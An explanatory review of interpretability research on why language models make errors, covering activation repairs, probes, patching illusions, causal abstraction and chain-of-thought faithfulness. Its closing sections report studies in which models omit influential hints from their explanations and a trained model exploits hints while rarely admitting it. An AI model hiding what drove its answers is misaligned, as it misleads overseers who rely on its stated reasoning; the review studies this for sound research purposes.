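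Biran and colleagues proposed that the model sometimes completes the first step too late. Different layers store different facts, so if the model identifies Lennon in a late layer, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. They tested this by copying activations from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that the model could run the layers in between a second time. In 32 to 66 percent of failures, depending on the model and on which word's activations they copied, at least one copy produced the correct answer.

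The researchers counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair of an earlier and a later layer worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. With that many attempts, some correct answers could be luck. They also reported that the method kept 100 percent of correct answers, but again only one pair had to work, so the figure doesn't show how many pairs would have made those answers wrong. A better test would be to choose one pair using half of the failures and try it on the other half.

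The timing evidence is mixed too. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later in failures, though sometimes only slightly. In the other two, it appeared a little earlier. In 22 to 59 percent of failures, the researchers never detected it at that word, although their method misses some cases. Running out of layers is a reasonable explanation for some of these errors, but a second pass might also help a model that failed for another reason.

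### Sums without a single method

Large language models seem to do arithmetic with many partial rules, unlike the tiny networks that add numbers on a circle, which use one method for every sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied this mainly in Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, here 158, and together they usually make it the highest.

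About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and 91 percent of these fitted at least one rule that the researchers could describe. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. This is solid evidence about how the model gets sums right.

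There is much less evidence about the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the failed sums had more neurons with relevant rules than the successful ones, contrary to the researchers' idea that too few rules might apply to them. But those neurons contributed slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. The researchers did not try to repair the failures, so this explanation of the errors is plausible but untested. It also covers only support for the correct answer, while an error depends on how that compares with support for the wrong one.

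A better-known arithmetic mistake is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce linked it to neurons for dates and Bible verses. The link makes some sense, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended on the format of the prompt. Replacing the layer 10 attention output in a failing prompt with the output from a working prompt corrected the answer, and the reverse replacement produced the error. Adjusting eight neurons that were unusually active in the failing format did not correct the error. Sandoval chose those neurons by a different method, so this is not a direct test of the explanation based on dates and verses.

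Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but ran the model with random token choice turned off, so the trials were nearly identical. Two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error in the question-and-answer format. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also found that any eight even-numbered heads could repair the error while no set of odd-numbered heads could, which is surprising because nothing in the network's design distinguishes even heads from odd ones. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which prompt format works. The intervention does not establish why the model gets this comparison wrong.

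### Writing a minus instead of a plus

A November 2026 study tested a repair much more thoroughly. Models sometimes get a single sign wrong in a long calculation that is otherwise correct. Qwen-2.5-72B, for instance, gave 323 instead of 83 as the determinant of a four-by-four grid of numbers. A determinant is calculated by adding some products of those numbers and subtracting others. The model wrote one minus where a plus belonged and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

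Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, collected sign errors from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were determinants and integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a new minus sign with each use. They replayed each model's solution up to the wrong sign, then measured across the layers how much higher the logit was for the sign the model had written than for the opposite sign. In most errors, this gap was largest in the last quarter of the layers. But the same was generally true when the model wrote the correct sign, so a late peak doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers.

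The researchers then identified a "minus" direction in the activations and subtracted it at selected late layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed the sign in 13 of 14 integration errors set aside for testing. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across all the models and tasks. From these results alone, they might have concluded that they had found the cause of the errors.

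But they also applied the edit to correct answers. In the same model and task, it changed all 24 correct minus signs. On determinants, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The edit makes the model less likely to write a minus, whether or not a minus is correct.

Another test supports the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues replaced activations at the wrong sign with averages from correct solutions, but this corrected almost none of the errors. Their explanation is that, at some of the layers involved, the activations are the same in correct and incorrect solutions. These layers help produce the sign, but the cause of the error must be elsewhere.

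They came closest to finding such a reason in Qwen. Two of its late layers always push the output towards a minus, even when the model correctly writes a plus, and a layer between them counteracts this most strongly when the model writes a plus. On this account, Qwen makes the error when nothing counteracts the push towards a minus. The account does not explain why the counteracting effect is missing in one problem and present in another.

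The repair rarely worked on Phi-4. The model's signs also appeared to be decided late, but the edit changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in integrals. In the determinant errors, the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. The researchers attribute the failure partly to about 15 layers writing the sign, so that when one changes, others compensate. But replacing the output of the top 15 layers with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. Either something else contributes to the minus sign, or the averages themselves favour it.

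Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions before scoring the errors they had set aside, and 23 of the 29 predictions were correct. They correctly predicted that Phi-4 would be the hardest to change. They also suggest that layers which always push towards the same sign are easier to correct than layers which strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. This fits their results poorly, because they describe Llama as the clearest case of the second type, yet its integration errors were the easiest to change.

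### Predicting which step is wrong

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked whether attribution graphs look different when a model makes a mistake. They replaced the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and had the model solve problems step by step. They built a graph for each reasoning step and summarised it with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to judge from these statistics whether the step was correct.

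They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Task | Classifier trained on the same task | Best other method | Classifier trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 55.1–69.6% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 45.8–61.6% |
| School word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 44.4–57.0% |

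The scores in the last column suggest that the classifier mostly learned what errors look like in one kind of task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning. A classifier trained on all three tasks together did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems, but fell to 65.2 percent on logic.

Even the best score is less useful than it seems, because wrong steps are rare. In arithmetic, only 1.2 percent of steps were wrong. The classifier would have to flag 37 percent of the correct steps to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

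Zhao and colleagues built these graphs at the end of each step, after any mistake had been made, so the graphs may contain effects of the mistake as well as its causes. When they built the graphs just before each step instead, the arithmetic score fell to 86 percent and the logic score to 68.7 percent, while the score for word problems hardly changed. These earlier graphs are better evidence about causes because they precede the mistake.

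The researchers also repaired two errors. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model had calculated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42, and it got the correct answer, −41, after they strengthened a multiplication feature.

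Both repairs make sense, but they are two hand-picked cases. Turning down the multiplication feature naturally makes a model less likely to multiply next, but it doesn't explain why the feature was so active before the addition was finished.

### What a repair can prove

If changing a part of a model corrects an error, that shows the part can influence the answer, but not that the part was faulty. For example, lowering the constant corrected the husky's label, but the classifier uses the same constant for the photographs it gets right. Similarly, the minus direction in Llama contributes to both correct and incorrect signs.

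A repair may also prevent an error without correcting the underlying fault. Suppressing the "known answer" features makes the model apologize instead of inventing a paper by Karpathy, but it still can't name one he wrote.

| Error | Strongest evidence about the error | Standard reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | Suppressing "known answer" features led to a refusal | Intervention, on one natural error | Why a familiar name activated those features |
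| Wrong option under a harmful purpose | Suppressing one feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% | Intervention, with a partly successful reverse test | How the model detects harm, and how training produced the behaviour |
| Two-step questions | Some copy repaired 32–66% of failures | Intervention, chosen after seeing the results | Which copy will work for a new question |
| Failed sums | Slightly weaker support for the correct answer | Plausible account | Why a particular wrong number wins |
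| 9.11 above 9.8 | Copying attention at layer 10 corrected one pair | Intervention, on one pair of numbers | Why the format matters |
| Wrong minus signs | Subtracting a direction changed 13 of 14 signs in one model | Intervention, with its effects predicted in advance | Why the model favoured a minus in those problems |
| Wrong reasoning steps | Graph statistics predicted errors on new problems | Prediction, plus interventions on two errors | What causes the patterns in the graphs |

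None of these explanations is guaranteed to be correct. They concern small or older models, and most involve answers short enough for researchers to locate the mistake.

The sign study has the most thorough controls, which also make its limits clear. We can conclude little from an edit that fixes a wrong answer until someone has tried the same edit on answers that were already right.

A failed repair is just as hard to interpret. Phi-4 kept writing the wrong sign after the edit, but the edited layers may still have contributed to the error if the wrong sign's lead was too large for the edit to overcome.

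The explanation for the harmful multiple-choice questions is the most convincing of these because it specifies how the error happens and held up in a test designed to produce the opposite effect. A harder test would be to measure the harm-detection features on new questions and predict which ones Haiku will get wrong, which should be possible if harm detection lowers the attention score of the correct option. The classifier for reasoning steps makes predictions of this kind, but without a mechanism that explains them.

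## How can a convincing explanation of a model's workings be wrong?

A successful repair can make a wrong explanation look convincing, as the edits to minus signs showed. Explanations can fail in several other ways, each of which needs a different check.

### The information is there, but the model doesn't use it

Researchers can train a probe, like the one that detected harmful requests, to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

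*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small counterexample. A model has to output 0 or 1, and one of its activations always equals the right answer. The logit for 0 is always 0, and the logit for 1 is that activation minus 2, which is either −1 or −2. The model therefore always outputs 0, yet a probe that reads the activation is right every time, including on all the model's errors. The errors come from the −2, which the probe doesn't measure. The logit for 1 also reveals the right answer, so the information wasn't lost before the output.

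Something like this may happen when language models invent facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a trained probe could read the right answer from the activations in 27 to 31 percent of a model's failures. But the same kind of probe trained on randomised labels also flagged 10 to 15 percent of them. Only the difference, 14 to 21 percentage points, is evidence that the activations contained the right answer.

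In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the features that a probe relies on. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and a probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. They divided the activations into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked them both by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and by how steeply the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" changed with the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though that is far more than the roughly two expected by chance.

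They then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the first row did poorly because their ranking ignores how active a feature is. A feature with a weight of 1 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the probe's reading, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. The ranking in the third row takes activations into account, and its features changed almost three times as many answers.

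The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses, but the attempt to identify the causes from the probe's weights failed. Removing the features on both lists didn't make the model honest. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test of 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. All these results come from one layer of one model.

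*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a larger gap in Qwen3-8B. Its probes read the current state of a task almost perfectly, but patching only the part of the activation along a probe's direction recovered almost none of the effect of patching the whole activation. The direction between the average activations of the two states was slightly worse for reading the state, yet patching along it recovered most or all of the effect. A likely reason is that training rewards a probe for separating the two states cleanly. A small, consistent difference can do that better than a large, noisy one, even though the large one may be what affects the output.

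### A backup hides the cause

Probes can make an unused part look important, while removing parts one at a time can hide a part that the model uses. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer whenever two neurons, A and B, together contribute more than 1 point to it. A contributes 2 points, and B is a backup that makes up the difference if A contributes less. Removing A doesn't fix the error, because B then contributes the 2 points. A therefore looks unused, even though it contributed both points to the original error.

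| Run | A | B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 | Wrong |
| A removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | Wrong |
| B removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | Wrong |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| A removed, B held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |

Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither caused the error. Removing both corrects the answer but doesn't show which one was responsible in the normal run. The test in the last row does show this, because it follows Halpern's rule of holding other variables at the values they actually had.

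Language models can also compensate for removed parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model while it recalled facts, and a later layer partly made up for the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts during training and so might be expected to produce backups. Because of such self-repair, a small effect in a removal experiment is weak evidence that a part doesn't matter.

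Testing pairs would reveal the backup in the table, but a language model has far too many pairs to test, and there may be more than one backup. Holding later parts at their normal values avoids this search, but it puts the model in a state it would never reach on its own, which can cause other problems.

### The experiment creates the effect

Researchers often patch a single direction rather than a whole layer, because a feature may be spread over many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input to its output. The left neuron copies the input but isn't connected to the output. The middle neuron is always zero, but each unit of activation there would add 2 to the output. The right neuron copies the input and passes it on.

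The researcher now runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 5:

| Run | Left | Middle | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, right neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along "left plus middle" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, left and middle neurons both patched in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

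In the fourth row, the patch has to raise the sum of the left and middle neurons from 1 to 5, and it splits the increase of 4 equally between them. This activates the middle neuron, which adds 4 to the output. The patch works as well as patching the right neuron, even though the left and middle neurons contribute nothing in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers trained a search procedure to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that represented the order of the names. When they patched in the value along that direction from a sentence with the names reversed, the model's average preference for the right name fell by 46.7 percent. Patching the entire layer should have reduced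 the preference at least as much, but it slightly increased it. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching along the direction reduced the preference by 13.5 percent.

The method sometimes works. Every layer adds its output to a running list of activations, and a direction in that list reversed the preference on average, both before and after the same correction.

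In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this check also rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, raising the right neuron by 2 and lowering the middle one by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the right neuron's direction contains a part that cannot affect the output. Without that part, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this check even the right neuron counts as an illusion. They also noted that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 had changed only 4.2 percent of the answers, against about 85 percent in one of their own studies of another model. They took the 4.2 percent result as a failure to find anything.

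Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure in advance. They argued that one direction that removes about half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer, because several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal. They also conceded that the labels in their toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because describing the three neurons with rotated axes changes the roles of the directions.

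The original warning still holds for explaining an error, although the reply makes a good case against relying on this check alone. The investigator wants to know what happened in the run that went wrong, and a neuron that was at zero in that run added nothing to the answer. A patch that activates the neuron can correct the error without being related to its cause. Comparing this patch with a patch of the whole layer is an easy way to notice the problem.

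The choice of replacement value also affects tests of whole circuits. Suppose a neuron outside a proposed circuit adds 2 points to the right answer on every prompt. Setting it to zero removes those 2 points, while replacing it with its average keeps them. Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for published circuits changed a great deal with such choices. A score of 90 percent therefore means little unless the researchers also say what they replaced the removed parts with.

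### Many explanations fit the same network

Even a perfect score may not show which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

The researchers first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

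They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons. In each, changing the neurons had exactly the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

Two convincing explanations of a network can give different causes for the same error. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If a network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, the first explanation implies that it failed to detect "both", while the second implies that it wrongly detected one input without the other.

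The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. These numbers are high partly because of how the test was set up. XOR has only four combinations of inputs (plus some random noise here), so an explanation can pass easily, and the researchers counted small variations as separate explanations. The number also fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, up to four. A language model has to do far more than that with its neurons, which may rule out many explanations, but nobody has shown that only one would remain. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

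### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

The algorithm method relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a variable and changing the matching activations have corresponding effects. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might have one variable for whether the repeated name came first or second. Researchers take the activations that supposedly hold this variable in one sentence, insert them into another, and check whether the model now gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

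Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. Any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite texts.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
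3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input. The translation can recover the input from them, run the algorithm itself, and output activations that make the network give the required answer. The explanation then describes the translation rather than the network.

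Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. Using a neural network as the translation, they matched the algorithm for repeated names to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The match was 100 percent accurate on sentences they had not used to fit the translation, but it broke down when the new sentences also contained new names. The translation had apparently learned something about particular names rather than about the order of names.

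Defenders of causal abstraction restrict the translation. The earliest versions assigned each variable its own neurons. Later versions allow a variable to be spread over many neurons, but only along directions found by rotating the axes of the activations. With this linear restriction, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task. This is the desired pattern, but Sutter and colleagues note that the match sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may perform some of the computation credited to the model.

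The restriction to linear translations is also an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses small recurrent networks that store sequences in a way that no rotation can separate into individual items. It also reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model, so linear translations are a reasonable default for language models. Méloux and colleagues suggest further requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out.

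### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method produces the same explanation for it as for a trained network, that explanation cannot reflect what training did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues used this to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some maps, including those based on plain gradients, changed as they should, but others, such as those from the popular guided backpropagation method, hardly changed.

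Those maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. If a map traces a husky's outline whatever the classifier's weights are, it can't help explain why the classifier output "wolf".

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and had another model describe the features. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained transformers. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a feature may be active only on the word "Tuesday". Such a feature is easy to name, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a feature plays a part in a learned computation.

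*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis, without proper statistical correction, found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

### Credit that doesn't predict behaviour

Some attribution methods that depend on the model's weights can still mislead people who use them to predict what the model will do. Two examples are integrated gradients and SHAP, which gives each input feature its average contribution over many combinations of the other features. Both methods are complete, meaning that the credits they assign to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. They are also linear, meaning that if two models are added together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

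Suppose two models each take one number as input, the actual input is 1, and the baseline is 0. Model F outputs its input unchanged. Model G's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any complete method gives the input a credit of 1 in both cases. But raising the input from 0.9 to 1 increases F's output and decreases G's, so the credit doesn't show which way the output is moving.

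Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They assumed that the method is complete and linear, and that the possible models include ones that behave differently near an input but have the same credits there. Under these assumptions, no rule for inferring a model's behaviour near the input from its credits is reliably better than guessing. For example, if a rule detects a particular effect of a feature in 80 percent of the cases where it is present, then for some models the rule also wrongly detects it in at least 80 percent of the cases where it is absent.

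The theorem is about the worst case, so credits may work better for the networks people actually train. It concerns what the model would do if the input changed slightly, and it doesn't contradict the credits as a division of the output. For a weighted sum such as the husky formula, the credits show both how the output is divided among the features and how it would change if a feature changed. But with a complicated network, someone who wants to know what happens when a feature changes should change it and run the network again, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend.

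### Catching a wrong explanation

Researchers found many of these failures by trying a method on a control where it should not have worked, such as random weights or randomised labels. In an experiment on multiple-choice questions, Eftekharizadeh (2026, *What Would Falsify It?*) found that the choice of control matters. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented this hint, and tested whether it affected the explanation the model gave afterwards.

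In the strongest case, the direction predicted the hint very well, and editing along it had a clearly larger effect than editing along a comparable random direction. Many researchers would have stopped there. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. Most of the effect therefore came from how the direction was fitted, not from which hint the model had seen.

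Eftekharizadeh lists a result that would refute each kind of claim:

| Evidence offered | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|
| A few parts account for most of the effect | Other parts of similar general importance account for as much |
| Patching in an activation that carries the hint changes the output | An activation that carries a different hint changes it equally |
| A direction predicts the hint and affects the output | A direction fitted to scrambled labels affects it equally |

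Such a list is useful only if researchers write it before they see the results, because otherwise they can keep trying layers and methods until one passes. Eftekharizadeh fixed the layers and measures in advance and analysed the final test questions only once. Agarwal and colleagues took a similar precaution with their predictions about sign errors.

Another good test is to try the explanation on new inputs that differ from the old ones in a way that matters, such as a husky on a white beach instead of in the snow. The translation for random networks worked for new sentences and failed only for new names.

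Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation experimentally. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. Researchers therefore replace that part's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent, do the same throughout the network, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. If someone claims that part of the wolf classifier detects snow, its activation for one snowy photograph should be interchangeable with its activation for any other. If the part instead detects pale ground, an activation from a photograph of snow at dusk may change the label.

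An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong, for instance if two of its mistakes cancel out or if the photographs never include snow at dusk. Eftekharizadeh treats a claim that fails a control as "not established" rather than false, because the model might use the information through a route the experiment didn't test.

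## What can be learned from behaviour and from the model's own account?

Editing activations can create the effect an investigator is looking for. Behavioural methods avoid this risk because they change only the prompt. They also work on models whose weights a company keeps secret.

### Running the prompt again

Because the software usually picks tokens at random, a wrong answer may not come back on the next run. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the only two possible tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 percent at temperature 1 and 98 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

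Even then, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order. In the arithmetic most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

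An investigator therefore learns little from a single rerun. If an error recurs in 95 of 100 runs, something about the prompt and the model reliably produces it. If it recurs in only 2, the original error may have been mostly due to random sampling.

### Changing one detail

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, and the prompt included a misleading hint: "My teacher thinks the answer is B." The investigator runs the prompt 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. In this invented example, the model gives the wrong answer 60 times with the hint and 10 times without. (Removing the hint also shortens the prompt, so it would be better to replace it with a neutral sentence about the teacher.)

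The hint clearly matters on average. But the investigator started with one wrong answer, and the model sometimes makes this mistake without any hint. If the hint never prevents an error, then 10 of the 60 errors would have happened anyway, and the hint made the difference in the other 50:

probability that the hint made the difference = (60 − 10) / 60 = 83%

The assumption could be false. A hint might occasionally prompt the model to check its work and avoid a mistake it would otherwise have made. To see what this changes, imagine repeating each of the 100 runs without the hint but with the same random draws. Both columns below fit the observed error rates:

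| Result of the run | Runs, if the hint never prevents an error | Runs, if the hint prevents 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with or without the hint | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong only with the hint | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong only without the hint | 0 | 10 |
| Right with or without the hint | 40 | 30 |

In the last column, none of the 60 errors would have happened without the hint. So without the assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 83 to 100 percent.

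Repeating the run with the same random draws wouldn't settle this, because the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the answer is a single token and the software draws a number between 0 and 1. If it always lists the wrong token first, numbers below 0.6 give the wrong answer with the hint, and numbers below 0.1 do so without it. This matches the middle column. If it lists the likelier token first, numbers below 0.6 still give the wrong answer with the hint, but without it only numbers above 0.9 do. This matches the last column, although the model and its probabilities haven't changed. For an error that depends on chance, the two error rates are more informative than a verdict on the single case.

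### Errors that follow the training task

Behavioural experiments have been more successful at explaining kinds of error. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet, they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

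One such task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 percent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was likely and 53 percent when it was unlikely.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that common tasks would be easier than equally complex rare ones. Ciphers that move letters by 13 places are over 100 times more common online than those that move them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

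These are good explanations of a pattern, because the researchers derived the predictions before running the tests. They explain single failures less well. GPT-4 failed on 87 percent of the unlikely messages, but also on 49 percent of the likely ones. By the same calculation as for the hint, and under the same kind of assumption, the unlikely wording made the difference in only about 44 percent of the failures on unlikely messages.

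The pattern also appeared in o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks was much smaller, but it reappeared when the tasks became harder. For instance, o1 was better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse when every word began with "i". It also formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost perfectly, but wrote far more reasoning for the rarer second-letter version. Both models are now old, and newer ones may rarely fail at these tasks.

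### Different causes, same behaviour

McCoy and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why o1 still favours likely text. The model may drift towards likely words as it writes its reasoning, or it may consider several lines of reasoning and favour the one with the most likely answer. Either would cause more mistakes on unlikely messages, so the accuracy figures don't show which one occurs.

The same problem arises with the teacher's hint. One model might copy the letter in the hint, while another might check the suggested option and accept it if it looks reasonable. The two models will make the same mistakes as long as every misleading hint points to an option that looks reasonable. An investigator could tell them apart by having the teacher suggest something absurd, but would first have to think of both explanations. Other pairs of mechanisms, like the two ways of computing XOR, give the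 same output for every possible input, so no prompt can tell them apart.

### Asking the model why

A language model can also answer questions about its own mistakes, but its explanation is more text from the same network and may not draw on the computation that produced the mistake.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Asked how it got there, Haiku described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph instead showed parallel routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition in a different way from how it learned to add. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the one. Anyone who relied on Haiku's account to investigate a wrong sum would therefore look for a carrying error, even though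 the model doesn't seem to use that method.

Models also leave known influences out of their explanations. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, three models chose a wrong option about 22 percent of the time, but 86 to 90 percent of the time when a sentence attributed that option to an expert. The expert's opinion therefore accounted for at least about three-quarters of their choices of that option when the sentence was present. Yet when asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 percent. Eftekharizadeh adds that an omission is ambiguous, because the text would look the same whether the part of the computation that writes the explanation never used the expert's opinion or used it without mentioning it.

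### Reasoning written before the answer

Chain of thought seems more promising because the model writes it before committing to an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier tests of whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing details to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert. These details shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) then gave six types of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

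In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, training led a model to exploit hints more often, but it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. An error caused by behaviour that training rewarded may therefore be especially hard to find by reading the model's own account.

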